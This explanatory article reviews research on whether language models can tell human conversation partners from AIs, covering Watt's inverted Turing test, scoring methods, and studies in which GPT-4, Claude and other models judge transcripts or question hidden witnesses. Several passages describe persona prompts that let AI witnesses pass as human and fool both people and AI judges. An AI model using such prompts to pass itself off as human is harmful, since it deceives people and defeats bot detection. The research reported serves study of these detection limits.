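# Whether language models can tell if they are talking to a human or another AI

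## What it means for a model to judge whether its partner is human

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. When products such as ChatGPT and Claude were new, their conversation partner was nearly always a person. Companies now also have models deal with other models, as when a buyer's assistant haggles with a seller's assistant. A model that answers posts on a social network may be answering a person or another program, and often nothing in the text states which.

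Researchers test whether a model can tell humans from AIs by giving it a conversation or a piece of writing, asking it to answer "human" or "AI", and checking the answer against the known truth. "Judging" here means only giving that answer. In some tests the model asks questions first. If it is right more often than guessing would allow, it has used evidence in the text. The experiments do not depend on whether the model has anything like a belief about its partner.

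### Turing's game with a machine as the judge

The tests descend from a parlour game that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in a 1950 article on whether machines can think. *The Turing Test* (French, 2000) describes the game. A man and a woman sit in separate rooms, and an interrogator who can communicate with them only through typed messages tries to work out which is which. The man pretends to be the woman, while the woman tries to convince the interrogator that she is the woman. At some point a machine takes the man's place. If the interrogator still cannot tell the machine from the woman, the machine passes, and Turing proposed that we should then call it intelligent.

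Most later versions of Turing's game drop the man and the woman. Instead, a machine competes against a person of either sex, or the interrogator talks to a single partner and has to say whether it is a person or a machine. French thinks the change makes the game harder for the machine, because in Turing's version the man and the machine were both pretending to be something they were not. He adds that failing doesn't prove a machine can't think, since plenty of people would fail if they had to play the computer's role, and nobody would conclude that they can't think.

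In all these versions, the experimenter uses the interrogator to learn about the witness, the human or AI participant whose nature is in question. In an inverted Turing test, a machine is the judge, and the experimenter learns about the judge instead. The machine no longer has to seem human, but it needs some grasp of how people and machines come across in conversation. These are different skills, and a program could have either one without the other.

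Some papers call this a reverse Turing test, but that name is also commonly used for two things that don't test whether a language model can recognise its partner. The first is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a website visitor solves to show that they are not a bot. A machine judges the visitor, but it does so without conversation, by setting a task that its designers expect programs to fail. The second is a game in which people imitate machines, for instance by ignoring the plain meaning of a question and making the sort of mistake a chatbot would make.

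### Watt's criterion

The cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996). He argued that people have an evolved faculty, which he called naive psychology, for predicting and making sense of the behaviour of others in complex societies. This faculty also influences the interrogator during a Turing test, and it biases the verdict because it disposes people to see minds.

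Watt developed the idea further in his doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (1998), where he prefers to call the same faculty "common-sense psychology". He writes that what a system does probably matters most to whether people credit it with a mind, but that appearance, familiarity and the medium of the conversation also matter. He says people also quickly check how similar the other party is to themselves and take similarity as a sign of a mind. He grants that this is bad logic and claims only that people do it. The habit can help a human interrogator, because whatever resembles the judge is likely to be human. A language model that relied on resemblance to itself would have to draw the opposite conclusion, that a similar partner is likely to be an AI.

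Watt reasoned that if the verdict depends so heavily on the observer, the observer should be tested too. His criterion requires a machine to succeed and fail on the same witnesses as people do. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) quotes its two conditions from the 1996 article. The machine must be unable to tell two humans apart, or to tell a human from a machine that passes the ordinary Turing test. It must also be able to tell a human from any machines that human interrogators identify as machines.

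A flawless detector would not meet Watt's standard, because it would catch machines that fool people. Watt wanted to know whether a machine ascribes minds in the way humans do, so making the same mistakes as people counts in the machine's favour. Someone who wants to know whether a model can find out what it is talking to cares only about accuracy.

In Watt's thesis, the machine must instead be unable to tell a human from "a machine of the same class as itself", whether or not that machine would fool a person. A model that could recognise its own kind would fail for that reason alone. The article's version, which Watt revised from the thesis chapter, is better because it ties the standard to how well human judges do.

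Watt anticipated several objections. A program could fake the first half of the criterion by answering at random, so the test depends on the second half, which he thought no program could fake without all the background knowledge an ordinary Turing test demands. A judge that faces a copy of itself might have inside knowledge, like a person who meets a long-lost identical twin and asks about eye colour. Watt proposed choosing participants to prevent this, which is harder when a few companies supply most of the models in use. He also conceded that the inverted test may be redundant in principle, because an ordinary test with no time limit and a sufficiently critical interrogator ought to reveal whether a machine understands other minds. But he doubted that people could stay critical enough, given how readily they ascribe minds to almost anything.

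### Questioning, reading and classifying

In Watt's test, the machine acts as the interrogator. Much of the later research gives the machine less to do, and the differences affect what a score means.

An interrogator questions the witness directly and can choose each question based on the last answer. French shows how useful that freedom could be by proposing questions that draw on associations people have never put into words. For example, the interrogator might ask how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a start-up computer company and as the name of air-filled bags for walking across swamps, or whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like pins and needles in the foot or cold water on the head. The interrogator asks a sample of the population the same questions beforehand and compares the witness's answers with theirs. Only a judge who controls the conversation can use this test,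 and whether it would identify a present-day model is an open question.

A transcript judge reads a conversation that someone else held with the witness. It sees the same words as the original interrogator but is limited to that person's questions and cannot follow up when the witness dodges one. It also cannot see the timing of the replies. Rathi and colleagues ran the first test of Watt's idea on language models in this form, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as readers of Turing-test transcripts. They also ran a parallel "displaced" test in which people read the same conversations.

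Classifying a standalone text, such as an essay, a news story or an academic abstract, involves no conversation at all. Rathi and colleagues group this task with transcript reading as "static" tests, because in both the evidence is fixed before the judge sees it. The two are still worth separating, because only a transcript contains someone's attempts to unmask the witness.

Statistical detectors, like language models, can also be used to judge whether a person wrote a standalone text. They measure how probable the text's words are, because models tend to write more probable text than people do. They need no understanding of people, which weakens Watt's expectation that telling humans from machines would require human common sense. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence of naive psychology. A good score on essays also doesn't guarantee a good score in a live chat, where the witness may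 be trying to deceive the judge.

### Scoring a judge

The usual measure in this field is the pass rate, the share of judgements in which a judge calls a given kind of witness human. The pass rate for AI witnesses means little without the rate for human witnesses. If a judge calls 70% of AIs human, the AIs may be convincing, or the judge may call nearly everyone human.

Balanced accuracy takes care of this. It is the average of two shares, the share of humans whom the judge calls human and the share of AIs that the judge calls AI. If *H* is the pass rate of the human witnesses and *A* that of the AI witnesses, then

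balanced accuracy = ½ × [*H* + (1 − *A*)] = ½ + ½ × (*H* − *A*).

Only the gap between the two pass rates counts. Guessing gives 50%, and so does a judge that answers "human" every single time.

Here are three invented judges, each of which has made 100 judgements, 50 about humans and 50 about AIs.

| Judge | Humans called human (of 50) | AIs called AI (of 50) | Pass rate of humans | Pass rate of AIs | Balanced accuracy |
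|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence well | 40 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Human default | 48 | 4 | 96% | 92% | 52% |
| Reads the evidence backwards | 15 | 15 | 30% | 70% | 30% |

The judge in the middle row has a human default, a tendency to answer "human" whatever the evidence. It gave that answer 94 times out of 100, and the text it read made almost no difference. Accuracy alone can hide this fault. On a sample that is 90% human, the same judge would be right about 87% of the time, even though it can barely tell humans from AIs.

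The judge in the bottom row answered "human" exactly 50 times out of 100, so it has no default, yet it got 70 answers wrong. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since someone flipping a coin would get between 40 and 60 right about 95% of the time. The judge's answers track a real difference between the humans and the AIs, but with the labels swapped, perhaps because it treats spelling mistakes as a sign of a human when the AIs in the sample were making them on purpose. Reversing all its answers would give a score of 70%, while doing the same for the judge with the human default would give 48%, which is close to chance. However, someone has to check the judge's answers against the truth before they know to reverse them, and a model in an ordinary conversation has nobody to do that.

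### How well people do

We can't say whether a model judges well without knowing how well people do. The best benchmark is a test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported in *Large Language Models Pass a Standard Three-Party Turing Test* (2026). Nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Some were undergraduates at the university, and the others were paid volunteers from the recruitment site Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with two witnesses at once on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other an AI. After five minutes, or fifteen in a separate replication, the interrogator had to pick the human.

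The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played some games with a persona prompt (instructions to write as a particular kind of person with a particular style) and others without one.

The interrogator must call exactly one of the two witnesses human, so it cannot call both human by default. Whenever the AI is chosen as the human, the interrogator is wrong about both witnesses, so the interrogators' balanced accuracy is 100% minus the AI's pass rate. The last column below shows balanced accuracy calculated this way from the UC San Diego figures.

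| AI witness | Picked as the human | Interrogators' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona prompt | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona prompt | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no persona prompt | 21% | 79% |

So human accuracy depends on the model and its prompt. The same people who identified GPT-4o about four times in five were right only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona, and changing the prompt was enough to move their accuracy against GPT-4.5 from one side of 50% to the other. They scored far below chance because they did notice a difference between GPT-4.5 and the real person, but mistook the model's manner for the human one. Bergen attributes the models' success to making mistakes as a person would, rather than to displaying knowledge.

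Watt's criterion does not quite cover this result. It allows for machines that people can detect and machines that people cannot tell from humans. LLaMa with a persona belongs to the second group, since its 56% was not statistically different from an even split. GPT-4.5, at 73%, belongs to neither. To match human judges, a machine judge would have to identify GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human about three times in four, which is an odd requirement for a detector.

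Bergen also told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, since they did much better when someone had written a persona for them. If he is right, models may also be poor judges, because a judge needs a sense of what distinguishes a person from an AI. The experiment does not test this directly, because its models served only as witnesses.

The benchmark also comes from ordinary people rather than trained judges. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large claims for language models, argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a machine that fools many ordinary people might not fool a trained judge. The objection is fair, and the experiment lends it some support. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online volunteers, possibly because they could quiz each other about campus life. Knowing what to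 ask seems to help a little, and a judge who only reads a transcript cannot ask anything.

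## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as readers of Turing-test transcripts

In 2024, Rathi and colleagues showed 500 Turing-test transcripts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from OpenAI, and asked whether the witness in each was a human or an AI. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, both worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, and some newer ones do much better at this task, but the old scores are still worth explaining because a lack of knowledge alone would have produced scores near 50%.

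### The conversations

The transcripts came from a public online game that Jones and Bergen (2023) set up for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* They recruited unpaid players through social media. Each interrogator chatted with one witness for up to five minutes, in messages of up to 300 characters, then judged whether the witness was a human or an AI, rated their confidence and, if they liked, gave a reason. Of the 4,730 games Jones and Bergen analysed, 793 had another player as the witness and the rest had an AI.

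Most of the AI witnesses were GPT-4, some were GPT-3.5, and one was the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. The language models played under many different prompts. The most successful was Dragon, a GPT-4 prompt that described a young, slightly sassy player who types mostly in lower case, misspells words and never writes a full sentence when a word or two is enough. Interrogators judged Dragon to be human in 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for real people, 22% for ELIZA and 20% for the best GPT-3.5 witness.

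The transcripts were hard to judge for two reasons. The software chose AI witnesses partly by their past success, so the ones that fooled people played more often. The witness Dragon played 855 games, while one of the weakest GPT-3.5 witnesses played 21. Some human witnesses also pretended to be AIs for fun, so a reader could reasonably mistake them for machines.

The 500 transcripts that Rathi and colleagues used included humans, ELIZA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with Dragon as the best-performing GPT-4 witness.

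### What the judges had to do

The prompt described each conversation as being between an investigator, labelled I, who was always human, and a witness, labelled W, who was human in some conversations and an AI in others. It did not give the number of each. The model had to return a verdict of "Human" or "AI", a confidence score from 0 (a total guess) to 100 (totally sure), and up to 300 characters of reasoning.

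The order of those three items matters because a language model writes from beginning to end. The model had already given its verdict by the time it reached the reasoning, so the reasoning could justify the verdict but not improve it.

For comparison, 109 students aged 19 to 31 read the same transcripts under almost the same instructions. After a practice round, each student judged a random 50 of the 500 transcripts, so about ten people judged each one. The table compares their accuracy with that of the models and of the people who held the original conversations.

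| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 64.8% |
| Students reading transcripts | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 reading transcripts | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 reading transcripts | 31.4% |

Rathi and colleagues report one statistical comparison with z = 1.75 and p = 0.81, which are inconsistent. A z of 1.75 means the result is 1.75 standard errors away from no difference, and p is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real difference. For z = 1.75 that probability is about 0.08, so 0.81 is probably a typo for 0.081. The difference is not statistically significant with either value, since both are above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the corrected value is a weak sign of a difference that a larger sample might have confirmed, while 0.81 would be no sign of one.

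### Why 36% is worse than ignorance

On 500 transcripts, pure guessing lands between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases, and both models were far below that range.

But a low score alone doesn't prove that a judge mistook signs of an AI for signs of a human and vice versa. Five out of six witnesses in the original games were AIs, so a judge who called everyone human would score about 17% on a similar sample. We need the pass rates to rule this out.

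GPT-4 did not have a habit of answering "human", since it called real humans human only 34.8% of the time. It judged 36.4% of all witnesses correctly, so if humans made up no more than half the sample, it must have judged between 36.4% and 38% of the AIs correctly. It therefore called roughly 63% of the AIs human, compared with 35% of the humans. Its balanced accuracy was about 36%, and reversing all its answers would have made them right 63.6% of the time, nearly as often as those of the original interrogators.

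So GPT-4 detected a real difference but interpreted it the wrong way round, though not with every witness. The next table compares its verdicts with the interrogators'. The interrogators' figures cover all 4,730 games, not just the 500 in the later study, so small differences mean little.

| Witness | Interrogators called it human | GPT-4 called it human |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 66% | 34.8% |
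| Dragon, the best GPT-4 witness | 49.7% | 70.9% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 0% |

On real people and Dragon alone, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 32%, compared with 58% for the interrogators. It was twice as likely to call Dragon human as to call a person human. On real people and ELIZA, GPT-4 identified ELIZA as a machine every time, as did GPT-3.5, but it judged so many real people to be machines that its balanced accuracy was 67%, compared with the interrogators' 72%.

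The models could recognise a machine that wrote like an old-fashioned chatbot, but they misjudged one that had been told to write like a teenager on a phone. GPT-3.5 and the students also called Dragon human more often than they called real people human, so neither group was reliable on this comparison either.

### The cue that pointed the wrong way

The interrogators' explanations suggest what misled the models. Jones and Bergen sorted 709 of these explanations by type. The interrogators mostly cited linguistic style, such as spelling, tone and formality, and social and emotional traits, such as humour or a lack of personality. They seldom mentioned knowledge or reasoning.

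When interrogators mistook an AI for a person, they often mentioned its informal tone, such as its slang and abbreviations, but they rarely did so when they correctly recognised a person. They mentioned a plausible backstory for real people but not for AIs. In this game, a conspicuously casual manner may have been a better sign of an AI than of a human, because the most successful AIs had been prompted to write that way. A judge who expected people to be casual and machines to be formal would have got the labels the wrong way round.

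Rathi and colleagues also collected their judges' reasons and sorted them by type. *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, describes a 2025 follow-up that did the same with a newer model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's reasons were broadly like those of human readers and mostly concerned style and social behaviour. But it was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar when it answered "AI", and an informal tone or humour when it answered "human". A persona prompt can control all of these traits. That fits the explanation above, although GPT-4o is a different model and its reasons are only indirect evidence about GPT-4.

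Another reason for caution is that a model's stated reasons for a choice may not be its actual ones. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond pass or fail*. Human and GPT-4 judges saw two written answers to a question about a short story, one from a person and one from GPT-4, and had to pick out one of them. The researchers worked out which features of the text predicted each judge's choices, then checked whether the judge's explanation named those features and gave their direction correctly. On their index of agreement between explanation and behaviour, people scored about 0.63 and GPT-4 between 0.10 and 0.18, so GPT-4's explanations were a very poor guide to how it had decided.

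The same experiment shows most clearly that GPT-4 could mistake signs of a human for signs of an AI, and the reverse. Half the judges had to find the human's answer and half the AI's. Zhao and colleagues scored them with *d′*, which is zero when a judge cannot tell the two sources apart, positive when it tells them apart correctly and negative when it systematically picks the wrong one.

| Judge | Asked to find the AI's answer | Asked to find the human's answer |
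|---|---|---|
| People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |

A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and repetition could tell GPT-4's answers from human answers 98% of the time. Length was the most informative feature, because GPT-4's answers were longer. As a judge, GPT-4 associated greater length with whichever source it was asked to find, which was correct when it was looking for the AI's answer and wrong when it was looking for the human's.

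In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had no stable idea of how people write. It seems to have leaned towards the longer answer whatever it was asked to find, so whether it read the evidence backwards depended on the question. The reversal in the transcript study therefore may not mean that GPT-4 had a consistent but mistaken idea of human writing.

Length can't explain what went wrong with Dragon, because its replies were short and the judges in the transcript study saw one witness at a time, so they couldn't favor the longer of two answers. The casual tone remains the better explanation. However, Rathi and colleagues used only one wording of the question, and Zhao and colleagues' result leaves open how much of the 36.4% depended on that wording.

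### How far the judges agreed

The models and the students often disagreed about individual transcripts, but the humans hardly agreed with one another either. The students reached the same verdict as the original interrogator on only 55% of transcripts, and random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The models' disagreement with the students is therefore little evidence that GPT-4 understands people in an alien way.

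Some of that disagreement probably arose because the interrogators were volunteers from social media and the readers were students. In the follow-up, Rathi and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of undergraduates, and agreement rose to 68%.

The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Human readers and human interrogators reached 0.43. GPT-4o reached 0.20 with the interrogators and 0.27 with the majority view of the readers. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, but agreement between people was not high either.

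### Fifty transcripts in a row

The students had an advantage over GPT-4 because each of them read 50 transcripts one after another and could compare the witnesses, while GPT-4 saw each transcript on its own. Rathi and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4 a random set of 50 transcripts in series, and its accuracy rose to 58%.

This is a large improvement for a change that involved no new training. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 could use patterns that appear only across several transcripts. A casual, misspelt conversation looks human on its own, but the same style repeated under different names suggests a model following a prompt. The series would also have given GPT-4 some information about how varied the witnesses were, so it might have stopped comparing each one with a fixed idea of what a chatbot sounds like. The experiment does not show whether either explanation is correct.

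The sample is also small. An accuracy of 58% on 50 transcripts means 29 correct answers, and random guessing would get at least that many about 16% of the time. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 did better than its usual 36.4%, but not that it did better than guessing.

Rathi and colleagues give two figures for the students' accuracy, and how GPT-4 compares with the students depends on which is right. The figure in their main results is 48.6%, which would put GPT-4, at 58%, more than nine points ahead. Later in the paper they give 58.2%, which would make the two almost equal. The slides for a talk they gave in January 2025 also list 58.2% for the students, next to GPT-4's 58%.

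The lower figure is almost certainly correct. According to the abstract, human readers were below chance overall, which fits 48.6% but not 58.2%. The follow-up gives the gap between interrogators and readers in the 2024 study as 16.2 points, and subtracting that from the interrogators' 64.8% gives 48.6%. In the results section of the 2024 paper, 58.2% is the share of human witnesses whom the students called human. The discussion evidently repeats this figure by mistake as the students' accuracy on all witnesses.

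The correction makes the students look worse and shows that they misjudged AIs more often than humans. If they were right about 58.2% of the humans but only 48.6% of all witnesses, they must have been right about fewer than 48.6% of the AIs and called more than half of them human.

### Did reading rather than questioning cause the errors?

Rathi and colleagues concluded that both people and language models struggle to tell humans from AIs when they are not questioning the witness themselves. This is plausible, since the reader of a transcript cannot choose the questions or see how long each reply takes.

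Being unable to ask questions explains the students' score better than the models'. Having less information should push a judge's accuracy down towards 50%, not to 36%, and does not by itself make a judge mistake signs of a human for signs of an AI.

Even for people, reading a transcript instead of interrogating the witness may reduce accuracy only slightly. The 2024 study drew its interrogators and readers from different populations, so the 16-point gap could have come from the difference in population or in role. In the follow-up, 111 undergraduates played 616 games as interrogators and human witnesses, and 50 others from the same population each read 50 of the transcripts. The interrogators were 64% accurate and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The readers were slightly better than the interrogators at recognising humans and somewhat worse at recognising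 AIs.

People also misjudge witnesses when they question them directly. In the interactive half of that research, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), undergraduates who questioned the witnesses called a GPT-4o witness human 77% of the time and real people 71% of the time.

When reading transcripts, GPT-4o showed some ability to tell humans from AIs, although its overall accuracy was 49%, close to chance. It called 81% of all witnesses human, and was right about 92% of the humans and 25% of the AIs, for a balanced accuracy of 58.5%. GPT-4, by contrast, had tended to mistake signs of an AI for signs of a human, and vice versa. GPT-4o lost its ability to tell the two apart when the AI witness used a casual persona prompt based on the earlier study's. It called that witness human 95% of the time, slightly more often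 than it did real people.

### Measured against Watt's criterion

GPT-4 did not succeed and fail on the same witnesses as people do, so it failed Watt's criterion.

The first half of Watt's criterion concerns machines that pass the ordinary Turing test, and Dragon is the only candidate. Jones and Bergen thought its result ambiguous, because 49.7% is no different from an even split but well below the 66% that real people achieved. If we count Dragon as passing, a judge that meets the criterion should call it human about as often as it does a real person. The rates at which GPT-4 judged the two to be human were 36 percentage points apart, so it was plainly able to distinguish them, even though it gave the wrong answers.

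The second half requires the judge to identify the machines that people identify. GPT-4 did this with ELIZA. But it judged roughly 63% of the AIs in its sample to be human, while none of the AI witnesses fooled the human interrogators more than about half the time, so GPT-4 must have missed many that people had caught.

In the follow-up, Rathi and colleagues questioned whether the criterion makes sense. Readers of the same transcript gave different verdicts 32% of the time, so it's unclear which person a machine should match. This is a problem if the machine has to reproduce one person's verdicts, but less of one for the criterion as Watt stated it, which is about which kinds of witness people can tell apart. A machine could meet that criterion by passing each kind of witness at roughly the same rate as people do, however much individual readers disagreed.

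### The same task with newer models

Rathi and Jones have since helped build a larger test of the same ability. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party Turing test that Jones and Bergen published in 2026. Each pair contains one conversation with a human witness and one with an AI, and the judge has to say which is which.

| Judge | Accuracy |
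|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Original human interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% |

GPT-3.5 was again well below chance, but GPT-4 was now close to chance. The witnesses and the format had both changed, so it's hard to say why GPT-4 improved. Seeing a human and an AI side by side may have helped it, as seeing 50 transcripts did, though seeing a pair of answers didn't help when Zhao and colleagues asked it to find the human.

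Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better than the people who had questioned the witnesses, which is further evidence that a judge can do well without taking part in the conversation. Reasoning before answering doesn't fully explain the result, since Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% without it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar improvement with GPT-5, which had to distinguish people's answers from its own and did not show the reversal seen in GPT-4. Its *d′* was about 2 both when it looked for the human and when it looked for the AI, compared with 0.77 and 0.27 for people judging the same answers.

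Progress has been uneven. Smaller recent models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, still scored below 50% on the transcript pairs. Nine models that judged spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026) averaged 45%, compared with 73% for people. Several of the models called most dialogues human.

Hager and colleagues say that Watt would have considered the test passed by a machine that performs as well as human judges. That is looser than the criterion he proposed, since two judges can have the same accuracy but be wrong about different witnesses. By either standard, a judge that beats people by more than 20 points isn't judging as they do. Hager and colleagues also point out that the best judges were released after the witnesses they judged and may have been trained on text from them. If so, some of their advantage could disappear against a new model.

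Newer models also have the weakness that Dragon exploited. Against AI witnesses without a persona prompt, Opus 4.6 was right 95.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 93.4%. When the witnesses had instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who is into video games and internet culture, the two models' accuracy fell to 59.0% and 57.6%. That isn't much better than chance, though human interrogators were right only 39.9% of the time against the same witnesses.

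## Seven models as interrogators of hidden humans and AIs

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read Turing-test transcripts in which a person had already chosen every question, but a model in a live conversation has to come up with its own. A 2025 preprint, *When machines judge humanness*, describes an experiment in which seven models did so. They almost never recognised an AI, and on average they judged AIs more likely to be human than actual people were.

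### How the tests worked

The interrogators were ChatGPT 4.5 (OpenAI), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), Mistral Large 2.1 (Mistral), Grok 3 (xAI), DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) and Llama 4 Maverick (Meta). They date from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, and all seven developers have since released newer models.

In each test, one of these models questioned a hidden witness, either a person or another language model. The AI witnesses received either a minimal prompt or a more structured one. The interrogator asked up to ten questions of its own, then gave a verdict with its reasons. The study also reports the probability that interrogators assigned to each kind of witness being human.

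The interrogators asked 1,714 questions over 238 tests. They correctly identified an AI witness in just three tests. On average, they gave AI witnesses an 88% probability of being human, compared with 78% for people.

### What the scores amount to

The abstract doesn't break the 238 tests down by type of witness or give the number of people whom the interrogators called AIs, so we can only put limits on their balanced accuracy. If half the tests (119) had an AI witness, three correct answers about AIs would be 2.5%. Even if the interrogators recognised every person, their balanced accuracy would then be ½ × (100% + 2.5%), or about 51%. If only 60 tests had an AI witness, the maximum would be 52.5%.

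The lower limit depends on how many people the interrogators mistook for AIs. If a model answered "human" whenever it put the probability above 50%, an average of 78% means that it mistook at most 44% of people. (Giving 44% of them exactly 50% and the rest 100% would produce that average.) In that worst case, again assuming AIs in half the tests, balanced accuracy would be about 29%.

On average, the interrogators gave the right answer a probability of 78% when the witness was a person and 12% when it was an AI. The midpoint of those two figures, which doesn't depend on how many witnesses were AIs, is 45%. That is lower than the 50% a judge would get by saying "50%" every time.

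So the seven models tended to assume they were talking to a human, and they also tended to interpret the evidence the wrong way round. The first tendency explains why they gave both people and AIs a high probability of being human, but it doesn't explain why the probability was ten points higher for AIs. The preprint gives p < 0.001 for that difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the same seven models held all 238 conversations, so a calculation that treated every test as independent would overstate the evidence somewhat.

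This combination would make it awkward to use such a model to keep bots off a website. The site could try to offset the model's tendency to guess "human" by requiring more certainty, for example by admitting only visitors rated at least 85% likely to be human. But if individual scores followed the averages, that rule would shut out more people than bots.

The AIs failed only three times in total, so those with minimal prompts must have passed nearly every time, unless there were very few of them. Human interrogators are harder to fool. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human in only 36% of games when it had no persona prompt. The persona made a large difference with human interrogators, and with Opus 4.6 as a reader, but it seems to have been unnecessary against these seven models.

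With a persona, GPT-4.5 was the most convincing witness in Jones and Bergen's test, but as an interrogator it caught at most three AIs. This is a clear case of a model that can pass for human without being able to tell when another AI is doing so. It fits Bergen's suspicion that models appear human without being good at working out what makes someone appear human.

### What the models asked

The researchers sorted the questions by theme and found that none dominated. Emotions and feelings made up 14%, memory 13% and behaviour 11%. Each model had its own focus, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet concentrating on mind and reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro on abstraction and creativity, and ChatGPT 4.5 on social and emotional matters. None of these approaches can have worked well, because the seven models together correctly identified only three AIs.

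The interrogators most often justified their verdicts by how authentic the witness's personality seemed (26% of reasons) and whether its emotions seemed real (25%). About half the reasons therefore concerned things an interrogator cannot check. Language models have learned from many first-person accounts of grief, embarrassment and childhood holidays, so they can invent memories that look just like real ones.

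A question is more useful if the interrogator knows what a human answer looks like, as with French's questions about odd associations or undergraduates' questions about campus life. "What is a memory that shaped you?" doesn't meet that standard, even though it sounds like a question about being human.

The interrogators' stated reasons may not reflect how they decided, since Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to its decisions. The themes of the interrogators' questions are better evidence because they show what the interrogators did.

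The human witnesses rated the questions 4.65 out of 10 for difficulty and 6.84 for relevance, and their tests lasted 18.7 minutes on average. If those tests had about seven questions each, as tests in the whole study did on average, each question and answer took more than two and a half minutes. A model can reply in seconds, but an interrogator that receives only the text of the replies cannot detect this difference in speed, and the abstract does not mention interrogators receiving timing information.

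The AIs may have done better than the people, instead of only matching them, because they gave fuller answers. Someone answering a chatbot's seventh question about their inner life may write a short, flat reply, while a model will readily produce a paragraph with a specific memory and a fitting emotion. An interrogator that judges by personality and feeling would then favor the model. This is a guess, since the abstract doesn't compare the answers.

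### A later test on a made-up dating app

Only one later study seems to have had models question humans and AIs one to one and decide which was which. Bot or Not?'s *Turing text editions* describes this pilot, led by Claire Hardaker and Georgina Brown at Lancaster University. They are interested in romance fraud, so the conversations take place on a fictional dating app, La Vida Lanca, where each participant meets someone named Alex.

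Before the conversation, each side rates its own ability to tell a human partner from an AI. The two then take turns until each has asked and answered three questions. A moderator relays every message so that nobody can recognise an AI by its speed. Afterwards, each side privately classifies its partner, explains the decision and rates its confidence again. The moderator then reveals who the partner was.

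The AI participants were two models, each with three levels of prompting. The lowest level contained only what the model needed to do the task, and the highest was meant to make the model's messages as convincingly human as possible. Both sides judge, so a conversation between two AIs produces two judgements of an AI by an AI. The table gives the results as of 1 July 2026.

| Judge | Partner | Correct answers |
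|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 0 of 18 |
| AI | Human | 18 of 18 |
| Human | AI | 17 of 18 |
| Human | Human | Data collection unfinished |

The AIs answered "human" all 36 times, so their balanced accuracy was exactly 50% and their answers contained no information about their partners. They defaulted to "human" more consistently than the seven models did, and they showed no sign of the reversal.

The pilot had only 18 judgements about AI partners, from nine conversations. Even if all 18 had been independent, a judge that recognised 15% of AIs would still miss all of them about one time in twenty, while a judge that recognised half would do so about once in 260,000 attempts. The pilot is therefore good evidence that these two models seldom recognised an AI in this setting, but not that they never would.

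The human result is harder to interpret. Guessing would produce 17 or more correct answers out of 18 only about once in 14,000 attempts. But people who know that their partner may be a bot might suspect everyone, and how often they accuse a real person won't be known until the conversations between humans are finished. Their 94% accuracy after three questions is surprisingly high, since the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's test never did better than 79% against any of their AI witnesses. This may be because the models were easier to spot or because people were quicker to suspect them.

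If the human score holds up, the AI judges fail the second half of Watt's criterion about as badly as possible, because they missed the kind of machine that people nearly always caught. They satisfy part of the first half, since they can't tell two humans apart, but only because they give everyone the same answer.

The two kinds of judge also noticed different things. One person correctly identified an AI because it kept using full stops when the person used none, and it didn't pick up on their tone. An AI, wrongly judging another AI to be human, praised the "Britishness" of its answers and thought they "felt like genuine, relatable human experiences". The person had noticed how their partner responded to them, while the AI relied on its partner's claims about itself, which are what a prompt can most easily supply.

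The person's clue might not have helped the AI anyway. Two models that both write in tidy, punctuated sentences will match each other's style by default, so a model that treats a matching style as a sign of a responsive human will count another model's style as evidence that it is human. A person who types in fragments will seem less attentive by comparison. Such a judge would infer a mind from similarity, as Watt said people do, and would get the wrong answer. This could explain why the AIs came out ahead of the humans in the seven-model study. One could check whether each of the seven models was most likely to judge a witness human when the witness ran on that same model.

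### Did asking questions help?

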